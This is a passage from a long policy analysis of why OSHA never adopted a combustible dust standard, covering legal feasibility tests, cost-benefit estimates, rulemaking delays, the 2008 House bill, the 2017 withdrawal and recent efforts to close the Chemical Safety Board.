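OSHA must also show that a standard is technologically and economically feasible. A standard is technologically feasible if a typical firm in the industry can comply using equipment that exists or that it can reasonably develop. This was the easiest test for dust, because plants were already using the NFPA's methods. On economic feasibility, a federal appeals court held in a 1980 case about lead that OSHA must reasonably estimate the costs and show that they will probably not threaten an industry's existence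 or competitive structure. A rule can pass even if it puts some marginal firms out of business.

OSHA commonly screens a rule for economic feasibility by checking whether its costs exceed 1% of an industry's revenue or 10% of its profits. A small plant with $2 million in sales and a 5% profit margin could spend $10,000 a year before crossing either line. That is a generous limit, but OSHA has to assess feasibility for each affected industry. In 1992 another appeals court threw out new exposure limits for 428 substances, partly because OSHA had assessed feasibility for broad groups of industries without showing that its averages represented the individual ones. A dust rule would have had to cover dozens of materials in around forty industry groups, from breakfast cereal to tyres.

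The legal test is more complicated for combustible dust because it is a safety hazard rather than a toxic substance. In 1981, in a case about cotton dust and lung disease, the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits when it regulates toxic substances. The Court did not decide whether the same was true of safety hazards. In 1991, the federal appeals court in Washington sent back OSHA's rule on locking machines off during repairs because OSHA had claimed almost unlimited freedom to choose how strict to be. OSHA responded with a list of constraints it would accept, including significant risk, feasibility and cost-effectiveness. The court approved that list in 1994 without requiring a formal cost-benefit test. Where a rule departs substantially from a consensus standard such as an NFPA code, OSHA must also explain why its version would serve the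 law's purposes better.

Judges review OSHA's findings for "substantial evidence" in the record as a whole, meaning enough that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, even if another would not. This test is a little stricter than the one courts apply to most federal rules. A persuasive accident report would help OSHA meet it on the causes of explosions, but would not make up for a missing estimate of what a rule would cost bakeries.

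The cost-benefit requirement comes from the 1993 executive order under which the White House budget office reviews rules. It tells agencies to regulate only when the benefits justify the costs, as far as the law allows. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, so a court will not strike down a safety standard for failing to meet it. However, a draft rule can stall at the budget office before any court can review it.

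### What a dust rule would be worth

A rough calculation shows how the order might apply to dust. Union representatives credited the grain rule with preventing 70% of deaths. If a dust rule did the same, it would prevent about 3.2 of the 4.6 deaths a year in the CSB's average. The Department of Transportation's guidance for 2024 valued each prevented death at $13.7 million, so preventing 3.2 would be worth about $44 million a year.

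Preventing 70% of the injuries would spare about 19 people a year. The same department values a serious injury at 10.5% of the value of a death, or $1.44 million, which adds $28 million a year. Treating every injury as serious is crude, because they ranged from minor injuries to severe burns.

Property damage is harder to estimate. According to the CSB, four explosions between 1995 and 2003 each caused "many hundreds of millions" of dollars in damage. If each cost $500 million in today's money, the average over the 26 years is $77 million a year, and preventing 70% of it would save $54 million a year. This estimate is the weakest number in the calculation. Damage at Didion Milling, for example, was only $15 million.

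The total is about $125 million a year. Dividing it by the number of plants gives the most an average plant could spend each year before costs exceeded benefits. Three plant counts are plausible. The first is the 427,000 in OSHA's table. The second is about 103,000, which includes only industries with at least one recorded incident per thousand workplaces. Those industries had nearly four-fifths of the incidents whose industry is known. The third is 30,000, the number of employers OSHA once mailed a warning because it suspected they had a dust hazard.

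| Plants covered | Break-even cost per plant per year, counting deaths and injuries | The same, with property damage |
|---|---|---|
| 427,000 | $170 | $290 |
| 103,000 | $700 | $1,200 |
| 30,000 | $2,400 | $4,200 |

At $30 an hour for labour, $290 buys about ten hours of cleaning a year, and $4,200 buys nearly three hours a week. The figures in the lower two rows are somewhat too high, because they include the benefit of preventing accidents in plants that a narrower rule would not cover. But the CSB's count is a minimum, and doubling the deaths, injuries and damage would double every figure in the table. Plants that already follow the NFPA's codes would also have few new costs.

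Even so, a rule that made every workplace in OSHA's table do much more than sweep would probably have cost more than it saved. A rule for only the 30,000 suspected employers looks much better. Its benefits could probably have justified regular cleaning and a periodic hazard analysis, though perhaps not new equipment everywhere. These sums are far below the $10,000 a year that the small plant in the earlier example could spend before crossing OSHA's feasibility screen. So for dust, the White House test was probably harder to pass than the economic test in court.

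### Why rarity weakens the signal

The calculation relies on a long-run average, which no official is in office long enough to experience. From 2003 to 2023, the CSB investigated four dust explosions that killed five or more people: West Pharmaceutical, CTA Acoustics, Imperial Sugar and Didion. Hoeganaes also lost five workers, but in two separate fires. Four explosions in 21 years is 0.19 a year, or 0.76 in a four-year presidential term.

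If such explosions happen independently and the danger stays constant, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of having none is e<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the average number expected in the period. For one presidential term that is e<sup>−0.76</sup>, or 47%, so nearly half of all terms would pass without such an explosion even if nothing had been made safer. About 18% of terms would have two or more, and the public would probably think there was a crisis even though the danger hadn't changed.

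The count is small and somewhat arbitrary. Starting in 2003 raises the rate, because two of the four explosions happened that year. Didion arguably does not belong, since OSHA's grain rule covered its mill. Without it, the chance of a term with no such explosion rises to 56%. But the choice of years changes the result only slightly. Counting from 1980 to 2017, which adds the three large explosions of 1999 to 2002, gives seven in 38 years outside grain elevators and a 48% chance of a term without one.

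The actual timing of the explosions was about as uninformative as the arithmetic suggests. None of the four happened during President Obama's two terms, from January 2009 to January 2017, which covered nearly all the time that OSHA was working on the rule. The Didion explosion came four months after he left office. At a constant rate, there is a 22% chance of a gap as long as those eight years, so the gap is no evidence that OSHA's inspections or warnings had worked.

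Rarity would also have made it hard to prove that a rule had succeeded. Even if large dust explosions continued at the old rate, the chance of the country having none would stay above 5% for almost 16 years. OSHA noted in 2009 that trends are difficult to project for a hazard like dust, because "facilities can operate for decades without an incident" and then suffer a disaster after a slight change in conditions.

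The signal is even weaker for a single plant. The Chemical Safety Board's list averages three fatal incidents a year. Spread over 103,000 plants, that is about a 1 in 1,100 chance of a fatal dust incident at each plant in 30 years. Most managers who neglect their dust will therefore retire without one. In every dust case the Board investigated, at least one witness said something like that the site was cleaner than ever or that nobody thought it could happen there.

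### Too weak, or in the wrong form?

The evidence on how dust explodes and how to prevent it was about as good as accident investigation produces. But the legal tests require evidence of deaths per exposed worker and costs per industry. The CSB's study included neither a count of exposed workers nor an estimate of costs, as one would expect from an agency that investigates accidents. OSHA's own inspections could not supply the missing figures. From November 2007 to February 2009, its inspectors issued 160 General Duty Clause citations for dust in 665 federal inspections, almost seven times the usual rate, which OSHA took as a sign that existing standards left out much of the hazard. But the inspectors had gone to industries they already suspected, so the results could not show how common dangerous dust was in American workplaces generally.

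The evidence was strong but in the wrong form for the legal tests, and OSHA could have fixed that by surveying a random sample of plants and visiting each one to measure dust and estimate the cost of the remedies. This would have answered most of the questions in the advance notice better than letters from employers who chose to reply. Better data might not have helped with the White House's test, because if a rule really had to cover 427,000 workplaces, the data might only have confirmed that the benefit per plant was small.

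OSHA could have avoided that by starting with a few industries. Five industries (wet corn milling, beet sugar, breakfast cereal, reconstituted wood and tyres) had only 557 plants but accounted for 52 of the 380 incidents that OSHA could assign to an industry. A standard for them would have been easier to justify on cost, and OSHA said in its notice that it might treat industries differently. But it would not have covered any of the three factories that exploded in 2003. The Board had asked for a general rule because it could not tell which industry would have the next explosion.

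## Why does OSHA take more than seven years to write a rule?

A rule for five industries would have been easier to justify than a general one, but OSHA would have had to follow the same procedure. *The Rulemaking Process*, a chart OSHA revised in October 2012, divides the work into seven stages. The first six end when OSHA publishes the final rule, and the agency estimates that they take 52 to 138 months in total. OSHA announced the dust rule in April 2009, so by those estimates it could have finished between August 2013 and October 2020.

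### The stages, and where dust stopped

| Stage | OSHA's estimate | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary work | 12–36 months | Research the hazard, meet employers and unions, decide whether to go ahead |
| 2. Developing the proposal | 12–36 months | Estimate risk, feasibility and cost; draft the text; consult small firms; get White House clearance |
| 3. Publishing the proposal | 2–3 months | Print it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and plan hearings |
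| 4. Building the record | 6–24 months | Take written comments, hold hearings, analyse the evidence |
| 5. Developing the final rule | 18–36 months | Redo the estimates, rewrite the text, get White House clearance again |
| 6. Publishing the final rule | 2–3 months | Print it and send it to Congress |
| 7. Afterwards | 4–12 months | Write guidance for employers and answer lawsuits |

The dust rule never got past the second stage, which includes much of the research. Courts require OSHA to show that a rule is feasible in each industry it covers. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how OSHA collects the data. OSHA's staff and contractors visit plants to see what the safeguards would involve and cost. They generally don't go as inspectors, so they see only plants whose owners agree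 to the visit.

A sample survey could have filled many of the gaps in the dust evidence, but the White House budget office must approve such surveys first. OSHA officials told GAO that developing a survey and obtaining approval took at least a year. OSHA had time for this, because almost six years passed between its expert forum on dust and the withdrawal of the rule. Silverstein (2012) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Michael Silverstein, MD, MPH* that Washington State, whose workplace safety programme he had run for ten years, routinely based its rules on random surveys of businesses.

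The small business panel is also part of the second stage. Congress requires only three agencies to hold such panels, and OSHA officials complained to GAO that theirs duplicated the later public hearings. They estimated that a panel added about eight months. In Safety+Health's *Road to rulemaking*, Finkel, a former OSHA official, put it at about three months. Both estimates are much shorter than the five and a half years by which OSHA postponed the dust panel. On OSHA's chart, the panel comes after the draft text and the preliminary cost analysis, so OSHA probably kept postponing the dust panel because it had not finished those.

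The remaining stages would have been slow too. White House review is generally supposed to take no more than 90 days, but OSHA's proposal on silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs, had been under review for fourteen months when Silverstein testified. OSHA also holds hearings before a judge, who may let employers and unions cross-examine witnesses, whereas most agencies only have to take written comments. After OSHA publishes a final rule, opponents have 60 days to sue.

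### The 93-month average

In 2011 four members of Congress asked GAO to find out how long OSHA takes to write standards, and why. GAO examined the 58 standards that OSHA had finished between 1981 and 2010 and considered significant, leaving out minor amendments. It measured the time from when OSHA published an advance notice or a similar request for information or, if there was neither, from when the rule first appeared on the regulatory agenda. To learn the causes, it interviewed current and former officials and outside experts from both the employers' and the workers' side.

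OSHA's standards took 93 months on average, or seven years and nine months. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years. The average time from proposal to final rule was 39 months, so more than half the time passed before the public saw a proposal.

If the dust rule had taken 93 months from the advance notice of October 2009, OSHA would have finished it in July 2017, six months after President Trump succeeded President Obama and almost four months after the agency actually withdrew it. Counting from the announcement in April 2009 moves the end only to 29 January 2017, nine days after the inauguration. To be reasonably safe from cancellation, OSHA would have had to finish the rule even earlier, because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent rule by a joint resolution, which the president must sign unless Congress overrides a veto. The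 agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. A president will rarely sign a resolution against his own administration's rule, so the danger is greatest for rules that an outgoing administration finishes in its last months.

The time OSHA took varied widely around that average, however. By GAO's dates, 28 of the 58 standards took less time than the 87 months between the dust notice and the inauguration. At OSHA's usual pace, the dust rule would have had a roughly even chance of being finished in time. The odds were a little worse for safety standards, since only 14 of 35 were finished that quickly. Safety standards took eight and a half years on average and health standards six years and four months, even though several experts told GAO that health standards were harder to write. GAO thought deadlines explained part of the difference, because Congress or the courts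 had set them for a larger share of the health standards.

The dust rule was moving more slowly than average well before the change of president. Standards took an average of 54 months to reach the proposal stage, which for dust would have been April 2014. OSHA still had not proposed the rule when it withdrew it, 89 months after the notice. But twelve of the 58 standards GAO reviewed took even longer to reach a proposal, and OSHA finished them all. The rule on locking machines off during repairs took more than eleven years to reach that stage. OSHA can therefore finish a rule after a long delay, but the delay gives more sets of officials the chance to drop it.

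GAO's average probably understates the problem, because it covers only rules that OSHA finished. Dust would never have entered the sample, and in 2012 neither would silica, which OSHA had been working on since 1974 by Silverstein's count. On the other hand, the 93 months include time when nobody was working on a rule, and GAO could not say how much.

The quickest of the 58 standards set new exposure limits for 428 substances, and an appeals court struck it down in 1992. The only other standard to be wholly invalidated covered ergonomic injuries, which come from repetitive or awkward work. OSHA had worked on it for years, then went from proposal to final rule in under twelve months. It assigned nearly 50 standards staff to the rule instead of the usual five or so, and other rules had to wait. Congress then cancelled the ergonomics rule under the Congressional Review Act. Two cases cannot show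 that haste causes defeat, and several other quick standards survived. But Labor Department officials told GAO that the 1992 ruling discouraged them from combining many standards into one rule.

### The faster routes

OSHA could once adopt outside codes quickly. The 1970 act directed it to turn existing federal standards and national consensus standards into binding rules without public comment, but only for two years after the act took effect. OSHA could have adopted an NFPA dust code that way. Most of the rules it adopted have never changed. Since that period ended, OSHA has had to assess risk and feasibility itself before making a consensus standard binding, even if industry already follows it widely.

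Some experts wanted Congress to reopen this route for health hazards. GAO cautioned that private bodies do not have to meet the same scientific requirements as OSHA, and that a shortened process might miss costs that matter to employers.

Negotiating a rule with the interested parties has not been much quicker. OSHA tried this for cranes, and the parties agreed unanimously on a proposal in 2004, but OSHA did not issue the rule until 2010. Silverstein counted nearly 500 crane deaths in those six years. The delay suggests that a dust rule would have taken years even if nobody had opposed it.

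The most drastic route is an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect as soon as OSHA publishes it. OSHA must show that workers face "grave danger" from a toxic or physically harmful substance or agent, or from a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. It then has six months to replace the emergency standard with a permanent one, but OSHA estimates that getting from a proposal to a final rule takes at least 26 months.

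GAO found that OSHA had issued nine emergency standards by 1983 and none since, and that courts had blocked five of the nine at least in part. *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (Szymendera, 2022) lists eight that dealt with asbestos, pesticides or other chemicals and one on commercial diving, which a court suspended.

The last of the nine, on asbestos, shows how hard the test is to meet. OSHA estimated that six months of a lower exposure limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found the projection too uncertain and thought OSHA could achieve much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rule. By the CSB's count, combustible dust killed an average of 4.6 people a year, or about two in six months. Opponents could also have argued that dust was an old hazard and that OSHA already had an inspection programme for it. An emergency dust standard would very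 likely have failed in court.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), also part of the Labor Department, has nevertheless used the same kind of power against explosive dust. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and GAO's report, and nobody sued over any of them. The latest required underground coal mines to add more incombustible material to their dust so that it would not explode. But MSHA has several advantages over OSHA. Its law covers "other hazards" and not just new ones, and courts review its rules under a more lenient test. It also regulates a single industry and must inspect every mine at least twice a year, so it already knows much of what OSHA would have to learn by visiting plants.

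OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until the COVID-19 pandemic, when it issued two. The first, in June 2021, required health care employers to protect staff from infection. OSHA withdrew nearly all of it that December because it had not finished a permanent rule within six months.

The second, in November 2021, required employers with 100 or more workers to mandate either vaccination or weekly tests. An appeals court suspended it the next day, and another lifted the suspension in December. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays Enforcement of OSHA’s COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing ETS* (2022) quotes the Court's reasoning that COVID-19 was a risk in many workplaces but "not an occupational hazard in most". That objection would not apply to dust explosions in factories. The health care standard is the more useful precedent for dust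 because it failed on timing even though OSHA was treating the pandemic as an emergency.

### Does procedure explain the delay?

The best-known general explanation is "ossification", which the law professor Thomas McGarity described in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He argued that Congress, the White House and the courts had imposed so many analyses and reviews that agencies wrote fewer rules, hesitated to revise old ones and turned to informal guidance instead.

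OSHA's early history seems to fit the view that extra requirements slow its rulemaking, since most of them date from 1980 or later. *Why OSHA Can't Regulate*, by the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, reports that the agency issued 34 standards in its first ten years. Silverstein noted that its early rules on asbestos, lead, arsenic, cotton dust and coke ovens each took one to four years. However, the Center also blamed political causes, namely budget cuts and agency heads who did not want to regulate.

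Jason and Susan Yackee examined Department of the Interior rules from 1950 to 1990 in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). They found that the department could still issue many rules fairly quickly, and concluded that ossification was less serious and less widespread than critics believed. This is good evidence that procedure does not paralyse agencies in general, but it is less informative about OSHA, which must hold small business panels, prove feasibility in each industry and satisfy a stricter test in court. A major safety rule that covers dozens of industries is also far from a typical federal rule.

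GAO's figures for OSHA itself are ambiguous:

| Decade finished | Standards | Average time from start to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 months |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 months |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 months |

OSHA's standards took less time on average in the 2000s than in the 1990s, although Congress created the small business panels in 1996. If each new requirement added time, the average should have kept rising. The 1990s average is higher partly because it includes several rules left over from the 1970s, such as those on scaffolds and fall protection. The number of standards fell by more than half in the 2000s, which is better evidence for ossification, but it would also have fallen if the officials in charge wanted fewer rules.

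GAO wrote that its analysis could not determine why the average time to write a standard differed between decades. Its director for the study, Revae Moran, told the Senate that GAO could not always work out why a standard had taken so many years, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

GAO named added procedures, shifting priorities and strict court review as causes of the delay. It drew these from interviews with people who had reasons to favour some explanations. OSHA's head, David Michaels, wrote to GAO that the worst obstacles were largely beyond the agency's control. David Sarvadi, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told senators that OSHA could speed up if its managers kept to their own deadlines.

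The dust case partly supports each explanation. By OSHA's estimates, procedure alone would have delayed the rule until at least late 2013. Procedure does not explain why OSHA held no small business panel in the next three years. Assistant secretaries, who run OSHA, typically stay about three years, and GAO heard that each new one tends to change the agency's priorities. An average rule therefore has to survive at least two such changes.

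GAO made only one recommendation, that OSHA work more closely with NIOSH, the research agency. OSHA officials thought sharing risk assessments could save several months per rule. The two agencies signed an agreement in April 2014, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. Silverstein had called the recommendation disappointing, since Congress already expected the agencies to cooperate under the 1970 act.

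### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate ten regulations for every new one, according to the law firm Orr & Reno (2026). A dust rule would now have to compete with other new rules for those offsetting cuts, as well as pass the older tests. On 1 July 2025 OSHA proposed more than 20 changes that would remove or loosen requirements. One would narrow the General Duty Clause for inherently risky professional activities. That change would probably matter little for dust, because plants can control dust without giving up their business.

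OSHA has to follow much the same procedure to remove a rule as to write one. In spring 2026 its construction advisory committee voted 9–0 against scrapping the rule on lighting at building sites, according to Sabitoni's *OSHA’s Deregulatory Agenda Faces Pushback from Its Own Committee* (2026). The vote does not bind the agency. Public hearings on its deregulatory proposals were due to begin on 19 August 2026, more than a year after OSHA published them, according to Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026). But OSHA finalised two small repeals, both of rules for marine terminals, in under ten months, so it can evidently move fast when it wants to and the stakes are low.

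A rule to protect workers from heat is a better guide to the prospects for a large new standard. OSHA proposed it in August 2024, under President Biden, and has so far kept it alive under President Trump, holding hearings in 2025. AIHA (2026) reported that OSHA planned a supplementary proposal for December 2026 and "final action" for October 2027. That would be 38 months after the proposal, almost exactly GAO's average, although the final action could be a withdrawal.

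OSHA skipped two regulatory agendas before the White House published the next one on 3 July 2026. Combustible dust does not appear in that agenda, even on the list of long-term actions.

OSHA's funding is also uncertain. In June 2026 the Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee approved cuts to worker protection agencies for 2027 (Poydock, *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies*, 2026). Democrats are now projected to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Occupational Health & Safety, *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027*, 2026). They could protect the agency's budget and question its leaders in hearings. But to pass a law requiring a dust rule, they would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

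The courts have also made OSHA's legal position less certain. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a claim that Congress had given OSHA too much power. The same year, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The Congressional Research Service has observed that courts may now re-examine what Congress authorised agencies to do.

If OSHA started a dust rule in January 2027 and took the average 93 months, it would finish in October 2034, after two more presidential elections and almost 28 years after the CSB first asked for one.

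## Who opposed a dust rule, who wanted one, and how did it lose its place?

Congress can excuse OSHA from most of the procedure that slows its rules, and in 2008 the House of Representatives voted to do so for combustible dust. On 8 February, the day after the explosion at the Imperial Sugar refinery, George Miller, who chaired the House committee that oversees OSHA, and Lynn Woolsey, both California Democrats, wrote to the Secretary of Labor asking for a dust standard. Less than two weeks later, two large unions, the Teamsters and the United Food and Commercial Workers, also petitioned OSHA for one. On 4 March Miller introduced H.R. 5522 with John Barrow, a Georgia Democrat from the area around the refinery.

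OSHA was still undecided about a rule when it gave the CSB its first substantive reply to the 2006 recommendations. The reply came on 27 March 2008 (House Committee on Education and Labor, report on the bill, *Combustible Dust Explosion and Fire Prevention Act of 2008*, 2008), more than ten months after the 180-day deadline. In it, OSHA's head, Edwin Foulke, wrote that the agency was still considering a standard, but that education, training and enforcement were the best way to deal with most hazards.

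### What the bill required

H.R. 5522 would have given OSHA 90 days to issue an interim standard, without public comment, hearings or a small business panel. Employers would have had to assess their dust hazards, write a dust control programme, keep surfaces clean, control ignition sources and train workers every year. The interim standard would have stayed in force until OSHA issued a final one, due 18 months after the bill became law. OSHA would have had to follow its usual procedure for the final standard and add requirements on building design, explosion protection and changes to equipment. Neither standard would have applied to processes that the grain rule already covered.

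If the bill had become law on 30 April 2008, the day the House passed it, the final standard would have been due on 30 October 2009. OSHA published its advance notice, which only asked for information, on 21 October 2009.

Congress had given OSHA orders like this before. The committee listed five between 1986 and 2000, on hazardous waste, chemical plants, blood-borne infections, lead in construction and safer needles. OSHA missed some deadlines, publishing the chemical plant standard about three months late and the permanent hazardous waste standard more than a year late. But it had issued an interim hazardous waste rule within about two months, so workers had some protection in the meantime. An interim dust standard would probably have done the same, even if OSHA had missed the 18-month deadline for the permanent standard by years.

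### The argument over speed

Most of the argument was about whether OSHA could write a good rule so quickly. Hardly anyone denied that dust was dangerous, though Foulke maintained that OSHA's existing standards dealt with the danger.

Supporters of a dust rule thought OSHA had little left to learn. The NFPA had issued its first dust code in 1923, and the committee thought further delay was highly unlikely to reveal anything profoundly new about how dust explodes or how to prevent it. The committee was right about that, but its argument was less convincing on how many plants were dangerous and how much it would cost to fix them, although investigating a single refinery would not have supplied those figures either.

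They also blamed the agency's leaders more than its procedures. Frank Mirer, a professor at Hunter College in New York, had told a House hearing in 2007 that OSHA's staff knew how to collect cost data. He thought the first barrier was getting political appointees to accept that a hazard needed a rule. He did not think White House review was an independent obstacle, because the same president appoints the heads of the budget office and of OSHA. Adam Finkel, a former OSHA director of health standards, pointed out that the agency finished three major health standards in 18 months from late 1996 and defended all of them successfully. However, OSHA had started work on all three in the 1980s, so his example is better evidence of how fast it can finish a rule than of how fast it can write one from scratch.

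The best case against the bill came from David Sarvadi, the lawyer who four years later told senators that OSHA's managers could speed up by keeping to their own deadlines. Testifying for the country's largest business lobby, Sarvadi (2008), in *Statement of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce*, granted that the hazard was real and that a properly developed standard "may be appropriate". His objections were mostly practical:

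- Nobody knew whether dust explosions were becoming more or less frequent, because the CSB's data were incomplete.
- NFPA 654, the main dust code, used the word "should" 113 times. OSHA would have to turn each one into a requirement or drop the passage.
- The code generally exempted existing plants, and a rule would have to settle how much of it applied to buildings up to a century old.
- Employers are more likely to obey a rule if they feel they had a fair hearing, and safety depends on most of them obeying without an inspector present.

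The CSB's early data has too many gaps to show a trend, as Sarvadi argued, but even a steady rate of explosions would kill people. His points about the code were stronger, and OSHA itself raised the question of existing plants in its 2009 notice.

Sarvadi was less persuasive about West Pharmaceutical. He told the committee he did not think anyone could have known in advance that dust would collect above the plant's suspended ceiling. The committee replied that NFPA 654 calls for sealing any space that cleaners cannot reach. A manager who had to follow that code would not have needed to predict where the dust would go.

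The committee's Republicans added that employers might have to pay to rebuild their equipment twice, because OSHA would write the interim standard without hearing from industry and the final one after hearing from it, and the two could differ. This was a fair criticism of the bill as Miller introduced it. Before the committee approved the bill, Woolsey moved some of the more expensive requirements into the final standard. On the House floor, Miller also gave employers six months, instead of 30 days, to install engineering controls under the interim standard.

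The White House came out against the bill the day before the vote. Its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2008) objected that a "one-size-fits-all" rule would affect as many as 200,000 workplaces and that 18 months was too short to analyse the costs. It warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. It also wrongly said that employers would have 30 days from the bill's enactment, when the 30 days would have run from the issue of the interim standard.

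The Congressional Record (2008) reprints a letter to the House in which twenty-seven trade associations opposed the bill. Bakers, foundries and plastics makers signed it, but so did car dealers, roofing contractors and building managers. The associations complained that a rule based on the NFPA's codes would give the NFPA a windfall, because it charged for printed copies. When Miller said that many of the signatories had little to do with dust, Joe Wilson, a South Carolina Republican, answered that home builders had just been in his office to say they were worried.

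Nobody in the debate knew what the rule would cost. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, put the government's share at $41 million over five years, nearly all for inspections. It could not tell whether employers' costs would exceed $136 million a year, the threshold at which the law treats a mandate on business as large. The rough estimate of $125 million a year in benefits, spread over the 200,000 workplaces the White House counted, comes to about $625 per workplace. That would pay for some cleaning and training but very little new equipment. Barrow told the House that preventing a single disaster would make the whole effort worthwhile. That view is understandable in a town that has just lost workers, but it would not have satisfied the White House budget office.

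### The votes, and a missed deadline

| Vote on 30 April 2008 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's amendment, including six months to install engineering controls | 412 | 0 |
| Wilson's substitute: OSHA decides whether a rule is needed, then has 36 months | 178 | 237 |
| Motion to exempt food grains until the Secretary found that the standard would not raise their price | 187 | 225 |
| Final passage | 247 | 165 |

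Wilson's substitute, the opponents' alternative, would have given OSHA a legal deadline for a dust rule, which it never had. The 36 months would have run from the end of the Imperial Sugar investigation, which by law OSHA had to finish within six months of the explosion. If the next administration had then judged a rule necessary, as it did in April 2009, it would have had until about August 2011 to finish it. Barrow dismissed the substitute by saying that having to "finish everything before we do anything is a formula to do nothing", and under President Bush's OSHA he was probably right.

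About 20 Republicans voted for the final bill. One was Jack Kingston, who also represented the area around the refinery. He wanted a study of possible job losses and was annoyed that the House had not been allowed to vote on one, but he thought Congress had to push OSHA. Even with these Republican votes, the bill fell 28 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the Senate never acted on it.

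In 2009 the veto threat disappeared, because Democrats now held the White House as well as both chambers of Congress. But that April OSHA announced that it would write a dust rule itself, which made a law look less necessary. The bill's sponsors supported the rulemaking, but no statute required OSHA to carry it out.

### How the rule stalled under its supporters

Jordan Barab was unusually well placed to write a dust rule. He had worked for the CSB and for Miller's committee before serving as OSHA's deputy head from 2009 to 2017. After leaving, he wrote in *OSHA*, an article on the agency's new regulatory agenda, that the Obama administration had made little progress on dust because of "the complexity and cost of controlling these explosions" (Barab, 2017). This was partly his own agency's failure, so he had reason to blame somebody else. In the same article he blamed manufacturers for the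 loss of a planned rule on styrene, a chemical used in plastics, but he did not blame them for the lack of progress on dust.

Industry lobbyists gave much the same explanation in the National Law Review (2016), agreeing with the official who had most wanted the rule that it would be complex. Jess McCluer of the National Grain and Feed Association thought dust had been a priority until OSHA understood how complex a rule would be. Marc Freedman of the Chamber of Commerce argued that dust was not an intrinsic hazard, since the danger depends on the substance and the setting.

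By then OSHA was concentrating on other rules. In November 2014 it had moved the dust rule to its list of long-term actions, which is for rules on which an agency expects to take no formal step for at least a year. It scheduled final rules on silica, employers' reporting of injuries, and falls and walking surfaces for early 2016. It was also working on a rule for beryllium, a metal whose dust causes lung disease. OSHA had already proposed all four rules, and it finished them between March 2016 and January 2017.

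These rules were much further along than dust, for which OSHA had not even held the small business panel, so finishing them first made sense. Most of them were also likely to save far more lives. OSHA estimated that the silica rule would prevent more than 600 deaths a year, the beryllium rule about 90 and the walking surfaces rule 29. If a dust rule prevented 70% of the deaths in the CSB's average, it would save about three lives a year. A hazard that kills fewer people should not have to wait indefinitely, but an official with time to finish four rules would have struggled to justify putting dust ahead of any of these three.

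### Withdrawal and after

The Trump administration withdrew the dust rule in March 2017, but the previous administration had already largely set it aside. President Trump had ordered agencies to remove two regulations for every new one. OSHA also dropped planned work on styrene, construction noise and vehicles that back over workers. Rules on chemical disasters, infectious diseases and violence against health care workers stayed on the agenda, although Barab doubted that any of them would get far under the new order.

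President Biden revoked the two-for-one order on his first day in office in 2021, but the dust rule still did not return. One reason was probably time, because OSHA would have had to begin again. If it had started that month and taken 54 months to reach a proposal, the average GAO found, it would have proposed a rule in July 2025, six months after Biden left office. OSHA can move faster on a high priority. It proposed its heat rule in August 2024, less than three years after the first formal notice. But heat kills about 40 workers a year by the official count, and OSHA had spent much of 2021 on its COVID-19 standards. Officials also had little recent reason to see dust as urgent, since Purdue University counted no deaths in agricultural dust explosions from 2022 through 2024.

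Two fatal explosions in July 2025 ended that quiet period. By then President Trump had returned to office and OSHA was mainly trying to loosen its rules, so dust stayed off its agenda.

### The attempts to close the Board

The Trump administration has also tried to close the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which keeps asking for the rule. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 was the sixth since 2017 to eliminate the CSB, according to Sherwood (2026) in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*. A spokesperson for the White House budget office told Sherwood that the Board was an "unconstitutional independent agency" because the president could not oversee it as he saw fit. The office also considered it redundant, since OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have authority over chemical accidents. In its *Budget Request FY 2027*,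 the Board requests $0 and describes this as part of a plan to "streamline functions across government".

The constitutional objection would apply to any agency with this much independence, however well it performed. The claim that the Board duplicates OSHA's work is easier to check. Both agencies investigated a fatal 2022 fire at an Ohio refinery, but for different purposes. OSHA proposed more than $156,000 in penalties, while the Board recommended that refineries adopt policies for handling chemical overflows. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025) quotes Courtney Malveaux, a lawyer who advises employers, as doubting that OSHA could replace the Board's expertise.

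Congress has preserved the Board each time. King & Spalding reports that the Board's fiscal 2026 budget was $14 million, only $400,000 less than the previous year's. President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026 as part of a larger spending act, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

But an administration can weaken the Board without closing it. In President Trump's first term the Board gained only one new member and built up a backlog of investigations that it did not clear until December 2023. It published the Didion report that same month, so the backlog probably delayed its updated request for a dust standard. By mid-2026 three of the Board's five seats were empty.

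The argument over the Board's fiscal 2027 budget began just as the Board took on a major investigation, into a tank of caustic chemicals that ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026 and killed 11 people. Republicans in Congress had proposed keeping the Board open but cutting its budget by more than 40%, to about $8 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill for the Interior Department, the environment and related agencies, which covers the Board, on 12 November. The fiscal year had begun on 1 October, so the Board entered it without a full-year budget.

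### Costs, capture and attention

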